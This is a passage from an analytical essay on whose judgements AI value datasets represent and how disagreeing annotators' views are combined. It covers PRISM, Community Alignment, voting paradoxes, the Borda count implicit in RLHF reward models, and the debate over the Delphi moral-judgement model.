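Neither study could show how people outside the United States would judge the same situations. Santy and colleagues tried to find out through LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in experiments to learn something about themselves, in this case how their answers compared with those of AI systems and of people like them. The researchers chose 300 actions from Social Chemistry 101, favouring those that seemed controversial, and 612 volunteers gave 11,294 ratings of how acceptable they were.

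People from different backgrounds judged some actions differently. Women rated "telling a woman what to do" as bad on average, while men rated it as roughly acceptable. Christians thought going to church to practise one's religion was good, while people with no religion thought it was just okay.

Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each action and correlated the averages with the original labels. The correlation was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.54 for those from African and Islamic countries and 0.45 for those from Latin America. Among ethnic groups, it was highest for white participants. Santy and colleagues conclude that the labels best match the views of people who are Western, white, college-educated and young.

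However, English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per action, while Latin America supplied only one or two for each action that anyone there rated. Averaging many ratings reduces the effect of individual quirks, so the English-speaking average would correlate better with the labels even if both groups held the same views.

A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without this noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the average's reliability. The last column of the table shows the corrected correlations, with reliability estimated from the agreement within each group.

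| Group | Ratings per action | Reported correlation | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 28 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Latin America | 1 to 2 | 0.45 | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| White | 10 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Black | About 2 | 0.61 | 0.74 to 0.77 |
| Native English speakers | 24 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Other native language | 7 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The correction is rough, and for the African and Islamic group it gives an impossible value above 1. But it suggests that much of the difference between regions, and nearly all of the difference between Black and white participants, could come from the small number of ratings. The correction removes less of the gap between native and non-native speakers of English. Non-native speakers may have different norms, or they may sometimes read a short English phrase differently.

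Santy and colleagues acknowledge that small groups limit their findings and that their volunteers, all internet users who chose to take part, do not represent the world. They also point out that people within a group differ, so demographics are only a proxy for what someone believes.

None of this research tested the question ValueNet's annotators answered, whether an event promotes or hinders a value. People might agree more on that than on what is acceptable. But if people tend to see their own values in a text, as Epstein and colleagues suggest, unusually ambitious annotators could find achievement where others would not. A team could check for this cheaply by giving its annotators the short version of Schwartz's questionnaire and comparing their priorities with those in national surveys.

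### PRISM and Community Alignment

Newer datasets draw on a wider range of people and include each person's answers. In the two largest, people choose or rate chatbot replies, so the data record preferences between texts instead of judgements about Schwartz's values, but building them involved the same decisions about whom to ask.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) aimed to link every rating to a particular person. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and living in 38. Participants first described their background, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many on subjects that mattered to them or divided their community, and rated the replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The samples from Britain and the United States roughly matched the census on age, gender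 and ethnicity.

The models' ranking depended on who was asked. Mistral-7b rose seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Africa, and Llama-7b fell seven places when they counted only those in Asia. Differences between individuals mattered too, since random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. They drew groups from the US and British samples, found each group's favourite model and looked up how other participants had rated it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others disliked. When only men chose, women and non-binary people tended to be worse off.

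In the US sample, the choices of 100 white participants suited the population as a whole slightly better than those of 100 representative participants, but suited non-white participants less well. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore prefer the all-white panel. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's first choice among the models shown.

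PRISM is still far from representative of humanity. Its participants all worked through one online platform, 99% of the text is in English, and white, Western and educated people are overrepresented. Regional labels can also be misleading, since 94% of the participants from the Middle East were from Israel.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examines how people's choices are limited to the answers they are shown, a problem that better recruitment cannot solve. Some users who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If every reply offered is secular, researchers cannot tell from religious participants' choices what they wanted.

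The team, mostly from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. Three replies were written to differ in values (for example, one traditional, one secular and one balanced), and the fourth was a language model's default reply. Most of the requests concerned two contrasts that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression.

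In every country, people's preferences covered all four combinations of these values. The English replies of 21 language models were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. That figure excludes every case in which someone chose the default reply. It also depends on classifications by another model, GPT-4o, which was 80% to 91% accurate on replies whose values were known.

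Researchers build most preference datasets by sampling several replies independently from such models. On average, only 15% of such sets of four replies contained a traditional one. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model for four replies that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 people from the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can study how judgements of the same replies differ.

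| Dataset | People | Where they lived | Published background | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueNet | 443 qualified workers | Not published | None | 4, merged into one label |
| Social Chemistry 101 | 137 workers | Almost all long-term US residents | Summary figures | Mostly 1, but 50 for 400 rules |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants | 38 countries | A profile linked to each rating | 1 |
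| Community Alignment | 3,603 participants | Five countries | Subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | At least 10 for 2,582 requests |

A developer who uses ValueNet as a target cannot show that its annotators represent any particular population. With PRISM or Community Alignment, the developer can say whose answers are in the data and give some groups more weight to match a census, but still has to decide which census to match.

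### Who should have a say

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, says that building an AI on society's views involves three choices: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum argues that designers have to make all three before the process starts, because society has no single view for an AI to discover.

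Good sampling is part of measuring people's values. A sample is representative if it resembles a population in the ways that matter, so someone must first choose the population. Baum illustrates this choice with self-driving cars, which can travel faster for the people inside or use less energy and pollute less for everyone else.

Suppose that 2,000 of a town's 10,000 residents ride in such cars, and that 70% of these riders want the cars to drive fast, compared with 25% of the other residents. A perfect sample of riders would show 70% in favour of fast driving, while a perfect sample of all residents would show 34% (1,400 riders and 2,000 others out of 10,000). Both surveys would be accurate, and a larger sample would only make each result more precise.

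Asking people to say who should decide would still leave the developer to choose whom to ask, because riders may well say that riders should and residents that residents should. Baum compares this to voting on who gets to vote, as when men in the United States and elsewhere voted to give women the vote. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem in democracy.

Users know the product and live with its mistakes, so it seems fair to let them decide how it should behave when the effects fall only on them, as with a feed that ranks posts for a single reader. Santy and colleagues make a related point when they defend specialised datasets for particular languages and cultures. In practice, though, the most active users often get more say than the rest. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and a vocal minority taught it to produce obscenities.

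Another option is to ask citizens, who already have institutions for making and revising shared decisions. This would suit a chatbot run by a national government better than one that people use in dozens of countries. It would also leave out people who can't vote in national elections, including children. About a quarter of all people are under 15, and Baum notes that leaving out the young can bias the result because, for example, they tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people.

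Public input is attractive because people should intuitively have a voice in decisions that concern them, and giving a say to everyone affected best fits that intuition. But who is affected depends on what the system does, which the consultation is meant to settle, so the developer would have to know its outcome to know whom to consult. If the cars drive slowly, for example, their effects may hardly reach beyond the town, while a worldwide fleet of fast cars would add to global warming.

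Those affected also include people who do not exist yet, whom no survey can reach. Baum argues that an AI based only on the views of people alive today would probably give future generations little weight, even though there may be vastly more of them. People today could answer for them, but their answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value later gains and losses compared with present ones. In some studies people cared more about the future than the present, and in others they gave the future no weight.

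Animals have interests, such as avoiding pain, but presumably no opinions on whether an event promotes universalism. Researchers can observe their behaviour or scan their brains, but people then have to interpret the results. It may be more sensible to take animals' interests into account than to try to give animals a say.

A value dataset can reflect such interests indirectly, because universalism in Schwartz's theory includes protecting nature, and a worker can mark an event as harming it. But how much that harm counts against cheap food depends on the priorities of the people with standing. Baum warns that factory-farm robots that learn only from humans could continue or worsen the mistreatment of livestock.

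Whoever chooses the population to survey can choose one that will give the result they want. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes how people could try to change society's combined values to influence the AI systems built on them. In the extreme, they might change who belongs to society, through policies on births or even genocide. A company that collects labels would only have to choose whom to survey. In the town with the self-driving cars, it could get a 70% majority for fast driving by surveying a perfectly representative sample of its own customers.

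## Combining many judgements into one

Even after a developer has decided whom to survey and has surveyed them well, the respondents may still disagree. The fourth premise is that someone can combine their judgements into one without making an arbitrary choice. Common methods of combining judgements give different answers, and the labels provide no basis for choosing between these methods.

### Majority, mean and distribution

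Suppose ten people rate two actions on a five-point scale like the one in Social Chemistry 101, from -2 ("very bad") to +2 ("very good").

| Action | Very bad (-2) | Bad (-1) | OK (0) | Good (+1) | Majority | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting photos of a friend's children | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Good | -0.2 |
| Wearing a hat at dinner | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | OK | -0.2 |

The majority approves of posting the photos, but the mean score is slightly negative. Majority vote ignores strength of feeling, so the result would be the same if the four objectors found the photos only mildly bad. The mean reflects strength of feeling, but it is the same for the photos and the hat, although the photos divide people sharply and hardly anyone minds the hat. The mean also depends on scoring "very bad" as exactly twice as far from "OK" as "good" is. If the developer scored "very bad" as -1.4 instead, the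 mean for the photos would be +0.04, slightly in favour of posting them.

A third option is to keep the whole distribution, here 60% "good" and 40% "very bad". *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) calls this a soft label and notes that soft labels have improved predictions in several settings. Soft labels distinguish the photos from the hat, but an assistant advising someone about the photos still needs a way to turn the 60/40 split into an answer.

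Even the full distribution of answers to each question does not show whether the same people lose every time. If ten people answer a hundred questions and split six to four on each, the distributions are identical whether the same four people are always outvoted or the minority changes. To find a persistent minority, a developer needs each person's answers across many questions. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that majority voting on subjective matters such as toxicity typically lets a Western, white and male perspective overwrite the others. How often that happens depends on who is in the pool of annotators and whether opinions divide along those lines, but a small group with distinctive views risks being outvoted in any pool.

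All three methods also don't account for who bears the consequences. If the four objectors were the only parents in the group, counting their answers twice would turn a six-to-four majority for posting into an eight-to-six majority against it, but someone would have to decide that parents' answers should count double.

Majority voting has a stronger justification when a question has a correct answer. If 101 people each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This is a good reason to use a majority vote to correct mistakes, but it doesn't justify overruling four people who sincerely object to the photos.

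### When the majority contradicts itself

Some judgements depend on others, which creates a further problem. Suppose an act is acceptable if it helps a friend and breaks no promise, and otherwise not. Three annotators judge "I left my sister's concert early to drive a friend home". The second thinks leaving broke a promise to the sister, and the third thinks the friend could easily have taken the bus.

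| | Helps a friend? | Breaks no promise? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. A developer who collects labels for the two conditions and works out the verdict from them will conclude that leaving was acceptable, but asking the same people for the verdict directly would give the opposite answer.

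List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a starker case. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so a majority accepts every condition, but all three vote against giving up the rise.

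Such conflicts need not be rare. If 60% of a large group accept each of two conditions, and their answers to the two are independent, only 36% accept both. ValueNet's labels for different values cannot contradict each other in this way, because serving security neither implies nor excludes serving benevolence. The problem arises when a developer adds a rule that combines several labels into one verdict.

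List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule does not solve the problem. They set three conditions for the rule:

- Universal domain: it works for any combination of judgements, provided that each person's own judgements are rational.
- Anonymity: it does not matter who gave which answers.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on each proposition depends only on people's judgements about that proposition, in the same way for every proposition.

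They also set three conditions for the result. It must be complete (for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (the group never accepts both) and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). No rule can meet all six conditions when the propositions include two independent claims, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction.

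The concert example contains most of the proof. "It helps a friend", "it breaks no promise" and "it is unacceptable" each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, because the first two imply that the act is acceptable. If it rejects them, it must, by completeness, accept that the act is acceptable. That implies that the act helps a friend, which the group has rejected. A similar argument covers groups of other sizes.

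Every way out gives up at least one condition.

| Condition given up | What the group does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Relies on people's views converging, perhaps after discussion | Nobody can guarantee that they will |
| Anonymity | Lets one person decide, as when a curator settles disputed labels | That person's view becomes the group's |
| Systematicity | Votes on the conditions and derives the verdict | The group may overrule the majority on the verdict |
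| Completeness | Accepts only what a large majority supports | Some questions get no answer |
| Consistency | Accepts the majority view on everything and all that follows from it | The group contradicts itself |
| Deductive closure | Accepts the majority view on everything but not what follows from it | The contradiction appears as soon as someone draws the inference |

List and Pettit think the last two leave a group too irrational to guide action, but dataset makers who take a separate majority vote on each question give up deductive closure by default. The fourth route requires a larger majority as the number of linked questions grows. For *k* questions, the majority must exceed (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is two thirds for three questions and 90% for ten. ValueNet's three-of-four rule would be strict enough for three linked questions but not for four.

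Voting on the conditions first seems the most natural method for a value dataset, but List and Pettit point out that people disagree about which questions come first. One person may infer from a broken promise that leaving the concert was wrong, while another may be so sure that leaving was right that they conclude there was no real promise to stay.

### What a reward model learns from people who differ

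Chatbot developers often ask people which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. The scores are meant to predict people's choices:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. The formula treats all the comparisons as if they came from one slightly inconsistent person.

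Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when comparisons come from people who really differ, the trained scores rank replies by their Borda count. This result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen replies and a model that can give each reply any score. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating another reply drawn at random, and it matches the voting rule of the same name. The scores follow this ranking because training adjusts each one until the reply's predicted average win rate matches its real one, and a higher win rate requires a higher score.

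Siththaranjan and colleagues give a numerical example that could describe three replies to a user who has lost a relative. The columns show how much each part of the population values each reply.

| Reply | 60% of people | 30% | 10% | Average | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious comfort | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| General sympathy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| A list of helplines | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

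General sympathy beats religious comfort 40% of the time and the helplines 90% of the time. Its Borda count, which includes a tie with itself as half a win, is (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.60. The reward model therefore ranks it first, although 60% of people prefer religious comfort, whose average value is more than twice as high. A rule that protects whoever is worst off would choose the helplines, which nobody values below 2, so the same preferences can make any of the three replies win, depending on the rule.

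The winner can also depend on how the developer prepares the data. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report that many developers first keep only the majority's choice for each pair of replies. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which counts how many others each reply beats by a majority. Under that rule, religious comfort would win.

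Borda's choice is not obviously wrong, since 40% of people get nothing from the religious reply. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours broadly acceptable replies over divisive ones, and that critics think this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value when people's differences act like the same random noise on every reply.

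More troublingly, the result depends on which other replies are in the comparison. If the developer adds two rewordings of the sympathetic reply, which people value exactly as they do the original, its Borda count falls to 0.56 and that of religious comfort rises to 0.58, so the most successful reply loses because it has copies. Halpern and colleagues note that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. They describe a correction that gives less weight to replies that have many others close to them, but someone must still decide how similar two replies have to be to count as close.

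People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who want religious comfort falsely claimed to prefer the helplines to general sympathy, sympathy's Borda count would drop to 0.40 and religious comfort would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training the chatbot on their comparisons makes it mention the grant less. This saves most users a little time but may leave poorer students without the information they need to afford a degree.

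More comparisons of the same kind might not reveal this. Suppose half of a population values reply b 3 points more than reply a, and the other half values it 1 point less. In a second population, half values b 1 point more and the other half 3 points less. Reply b is better on average in the first population and worse in the second, but both populations split evenly between the replies, so no method can distinguish them using those votes. Halpern and colleagues describe ways to learn more, such as asking each person for two comparisons or recording how long they take to answer. Both rely on assumptions about how people choose.

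Siththaranjan and colleagues tried predicting a distribution of scores for each reply. Their data mixed comparisons made for helpfulness with others made for harmlessness, without labelling which was which. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. A model that predicted a distribution and ranked each reply by its low end did so in 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. But ranking by the low end is also a rule for combining judgements. It favours whoever objects most, which is sensible for dangerous requests but would let a few people block a harmless reply that most users like.

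### How far the result can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average value pooling can lose. They define distortion as the highest average value that any system could achieve, divided by the average that a method achieves, in the worst case. Values run from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how reliably people choose the reply they value more. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

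D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

When β is 1, a person who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first only 73% of the time, and D is 1.08. When β is 5, the person chooses it 99.3% of the time, and D is 2.53. The possible loss grows as people become more reliable, because people who almost always pick their favourite give the same answer whether their preference is mild or strong. When people sometimes pick the reply they value less, how often they do so gives some indication of how strongly they feel.

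The proof uses a minority with intense preferences. For example, suppose β is 5 and 20% of people value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special reply at 0 and all others at 0.1. Votes then split almost evenly between any two replies, although the special reply has an average value of 0.20 and the others 0.08. A method that uses only the votes cannot identify the special reply better than chance.

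Standard RLHF can do worse than this minimum, with a distortion of up to D², or 6.4 when β is 5. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback matches the minimum. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head votes. If one reply beats every other by a majority, it always gives that reply. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, it varies its replies.

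In practice, developers keep the trained chatbot fairly close to the original model. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning's stays at D. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, however, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues find that RLHF comes close to the best possible average when people compare the kinds of reply that the original model tends to produce. When people compare other kinds of reply, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The two papers, which share an author (Haghtalab), are compatible because the exponential loss comes from a case with an extreme mismatch.

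These results concern reward models that can give every reply its own score. In practice, reward models must predict scores for new replies from features of the text. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can violate even unanimity, because a model may fit most comparisons well but still rank a reply below one that everybody likes less. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a method based on the Copeland rule that avoids this and also respects majority preferences, and examines the trade-offs of such guarantees.

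### Choosing a rule for a reason

A deployed system has to do something, and even refusing to advise on the photos or listing both views affects people. Developers therefore can't wait for a perfect rule, but that doesn't determine which rule they should use.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should learn from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options, and three respected voting rules each pick a different winner. Arrow's theorem, from 1951, gives a general reason to expect difficulty in combining rankings. It applies to any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and consistent group ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences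 and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, it must always follow one particular person's ranking.

The economist Eric Maskin thinks Arrow's independence condition is too strict, because comparing two options in isolation ignores how strongly people feel. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2025) relaxes the condition just enough to allow for intensity, and shows that only the Borda count satisfies the relaxed version together with several widely accepted conditions. This is a principled defence of the rule that RLHF follows unintentionally. But the Borda count can infer how strongly people prefer one option to another only from how many options they rank between the two. The 60% in the bereavement example rank religious comfort one place above sympathy and sympathy one place above the helplines, so the Borda count treats the gap between 10 and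 3 as equal to the gap between 3 and 2.

Developers can also start from the effects they want a system to have on people. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's view is a weighted sum of features, much like the formula with value weights that separated Ana from Ben. This lets them calculate how a system's choices affect each person, and find the system that produces the most total welfare without harming any individual or group beyond a set limit. They apply the method to people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems.

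They also show that under some rules, people gain nothing by lying. One such rule is to pick a person at random and follow that person's preferences throughout. Everyone has the same chance of being picked, but the system may then serve a small minority to the detriment of everyone else.

A developer who adopts one of these rules and explains why has not chosen arbitrarily, so the fourth premise can be met in that sense. But the reasons have to come from outside the labels, because the developer cannot work out from the ratings of the three replies whether to favour the highest average, the widest acceptance or the people who are worst off.

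### Several answers instead of one

A chatbot can avoid some choices by giving more than one answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest rules that select several replies to represent a range of views, which the chatbot could present as a list. This would suit the question about the photos, where a user might want to hear the cases for and against posting them. The developer still has to decide how long to make the list and how much support a view needs to appear on it. A list of two might leave out a view held by a fifth of the population.

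A chatbot can also vary its answer in proportion to people's views. Forty per cent of users would then hear that posting the photos is very bad, and the rest would hear that it is good. This keeps the minority view, but the advice each user gets depends on chance, which is easier to accept for story ideas than for medical decisions.

Personalisation avoids more conflicts. If a chatbot adapts to each user, the bereaved person who wants religious comfort can have it without imposing it on others. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to limit it. Those limits have to apply to everyone, including people who would set them differently. Suppose a user wants help reading a partner's private messages and the partner would want the chatbot to refuse. The chatbot cannot satisfy both, so someone has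 to decide whose preference it follows.

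## From what people judge right to what an AI should do

The fifth premise is that an AI should follow what people on the whole judge right. This needs a defence even if a developer has recruited the right people and combined their answers by a well-chosen rule. Researchers have debated it most directly over Delphi, the moral-judgement model whose users supplied the queries for ValuePrism.

### A model trained on 1.7 million judgements

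The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021. A user types in a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returns a short verdict, in this case "it's bad". It also classifies the situation as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and defends the thinking behind it.

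Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements compiled mainly from four earlier datasets. About 1.5 million of these come from the 292,000 rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101, which they expanded using templates. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired the new sentence with the answer "no, it is kind". They also gave actions different amounts of background, rephrased them as questions and varied the punctuation.

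Delphi's verdicts matched the crowd's 92.8% of the time on examples it had not seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Delphi's figure seems to come from 1,000 examples, with three crowdworkers judging by majority vote whether each answer was plausible. The comparison favours Delphi because GPT-4 saw no examples of the task. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% once the researchers showed it some. Part of Delphi's lead therefore probably came from learning the Norm Bank's phrasing and categories.

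Delphi handled changes of context well. Its verdict was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. But other outputs were absurd. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, report that the first version rated violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children as immoral, and that a later version rated spending $15 million on their Christmas presents as acceptable. Users also quickly found prompts that produced racist and sexist verdicts, and the institute added a disclaimer within days.

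Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for social bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people. This gave 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every answer that denied someone a right as evidence of bias. Delphi failed on 1.3% of the statements overall and on 6.1% of those about economic groups, such as homeless people. When "have the right" was changed to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the original failures may therefore accurately describe a world in which these groups lack rights in practice.

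### The case for learning from examples

One of the two reasons Jiang and colleagues give for training a model on examples instead of giving it rules is that rules can conflict. When a lie would protect a loved one's feelings, for example, the rule against lying conflicts with the rule against hurting people, and they argue that AI systems struggle to apply abstract rules in such cases. This reason is somewhat weaker now that chatbots can discuss both rules at length, but someone still has to decide which rule prevails.

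Their other reason concerns the fifth premise. People who write moral rules for a machine have to decide which principles to consider, and their own values influence that decision. Researchers who collect many people's judgements about simple, familiar situations make fewer such decisions. Jiang and colleagues concede that nobody can avoid value choices completely, but consider minimizing them a strong advantage.

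This is a fair objection to a small team writing a moral code for everyone, but learning from examples can also produce moral commitments that nobody chose. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) tests Delphi with questions from standard morality questionnaires. Delphi agreed with every statement that all people's welfare counts equally, and with no statement that harming someone can be acceptable for the greater good. Philosophers have long disagreed about the second idea, and Delphi's developers never took a position on it.

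Jiang and colleagues say that a model like Delphi needs top-down principles as well as people's judgments, to correct prejudices that its annotators share. They tried two ways of doing this. First, they had crowdworkers correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the public demonstration, many of them about race, gender or other identities. Training on these corrections lowered the failure rate on the human rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%.

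The second method combines Delphi's verdicts with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Given the phrase "mass genocide for greater good", the program collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase, its parts and paraphrases. It then adds the verdicts that follow from the rules and discards those that fit badly with the rest. The final verdict is the majority of those that remain. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult, morally charged queries and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

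However, the correct answers in both tests were crowdworkers' labels, so the tests could not show that Gert's rules correct an error that the whole crowd makes. The human rights test could, because its standard came from the Universal Declaration. Jiang and colleagues sided with the Declaration when Delphi's verdicts conflicted with it, so they too make exceptions to the fifth premise.

### Verdicts and predictions

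Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to training models to make moral judgements at all. They first argue that any system that issues moral verdicts is normative, whatever data it learned from. Jiang and colleagues call Delphi descriptive because it predicts what their participants would say. But Delphi outputs "it's rude" rather than "most of our American crowdworkers would call this rude", so users learn how to behave rather than what the crowdworkers think.

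A developer could meet this objection by presenting the model's output only as a prediction of what people would judge right. But Delphi would be a poor measure of public opinion. Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, compared its output on American social issues with answers from a voting-advice website, whose millions of users are not a representative sample. Delphi was no less certain about issues that divided the public than about those on which people agreed. Its output was also about 11 percentage points closer to Democrats' answers than to those of all users, and 14 points further from Republicans'.

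Delphi's developers have used it not only to predict moral judgements but also to choose the most moral continuation of a story, and other researchers have used it to steer game-playing agents away from harmful actions. In these applications, the predicted judgement becomes the standard for what a system does. The fifth premise concerns this use, and calling the data descriptive gives no reason for it. The argument leaves open whether there is such a reason.

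Talat and colleagues add that conflicting views, though welcome in a survey, would make a normative system contradict itself. This does not follow, since a court can hear witnesses who disagree and still reach a consistent verdict if it has some way to weigh their testimony.

Their more convincing objection is that many of Delphi's verdicts have little to do with morality. Its output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is health advice. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included all kinds of norms, citing psychologists who find no coherent boundary between moral and conventional ones. The psychologists may be right, but a developer who wants a system to follow these labels needs to know whether "bad" means wrong, impolite or unhealthy.

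### The ox and the majority

In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average guess in a contest to judge the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues argue that averaging works there because an ox has a single weight that anyone can verify. They say morality has no single, verifiable answer, so treating the two alike is a category error.

Philosophers who believe in moral facts would reject part of this, since a question can have a right answer even if nobody can check it in a way that satisfies everyone. Even so, Galton knew the crowd had done well only because someone weighed the animal. If everyone had guessed 50 kilograms too high, their agreement would not have revealed the error. Annotators who agree that an act is wrong could likewise all be mistaken, and there is no measurement like the animal's weight to check their judgment against.

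History gives reason to worry about shared errors. Talat and colleagues mention slavery in the 19th century and homophobia in the 20th, which both had wide public support, and prejudice against Roma people, which most people in parts of Europe still hold. A model trained on typical judgements from those times and places would have learned these views. If "right" meant "what most people judge right", the first abolitionists would have been wrong about slavery until they had persuaded a majority. Hardly anyone believes that, so the fifth premise fails as a definition of "right".

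People's moral judgements might still be evidence of what is right. Majorities have been badly wrong about some things, but so have philosophers and governments. People who recognise these errors today also rely on moral judgement, as Talat and colleagues do when they state that discrimination against Roma is unethical. Jiang and colleagues point to research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between the moral systems of different societies. Such agreement is a reason for confidence in easy cases, such as the judgement that unprovoked killing is wrong. It is weaker support when most of the people consulted benefit from an arrangement and those who suffer from it have no say.

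### The right to argue back

Talat and colleagues also argue that ethics needs disagreement. Societies changed their minds about slavery because people publicly challenged accepted views. A model that turns existing judgements into verdicts relies on majority opinion but gives nobody a chance to reply, which they call "populism without democracy". It also obscures who is responsible for the verdicts. The crowdworkers do not know what verdicts the model will produce from their answers, and the developer can present those verdicts as public opinion.

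Jiang and colleagues have published their data and model, so critics can examine them. Correcting the model's verdicts on queries from the demonstration also exposed some errors. But the team chose the queries and hired crowdworkers to make the corrections, so users who objected to a verdict had no right to have their objections considered.

This objection applies however capable or accurate a model is, and it also applies to rules that a company writes itself. A law that reflects majority opinion can still be legitimate, partly because citizens know who passed it and can campaign to repeal it. A developer could offer something similar by publishing the reasons for a system's standards, naming the people responsible for them and setting up a way to appeal. This would do more to justify the standards than collecting more labels.

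Talat and colleagues would prefer to avoid automated moral judgement altogether. They think designers can often make AI safer without giving it any understanding of ethics, just as a seat belt makes a car safer. This is good advice for many products, but it is less helpful to the developer of a chatbot whose users ask whether to report a brother to the police.

### Rawls's conditions and the crowd

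Jiang and colleagues say that the philosopher John Rawls anticipated their method. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls proposed collecting judgements about particular cases and looking for principles that would account for them. But he set strict conditions on whose judgements to use and how people should arrive at them.

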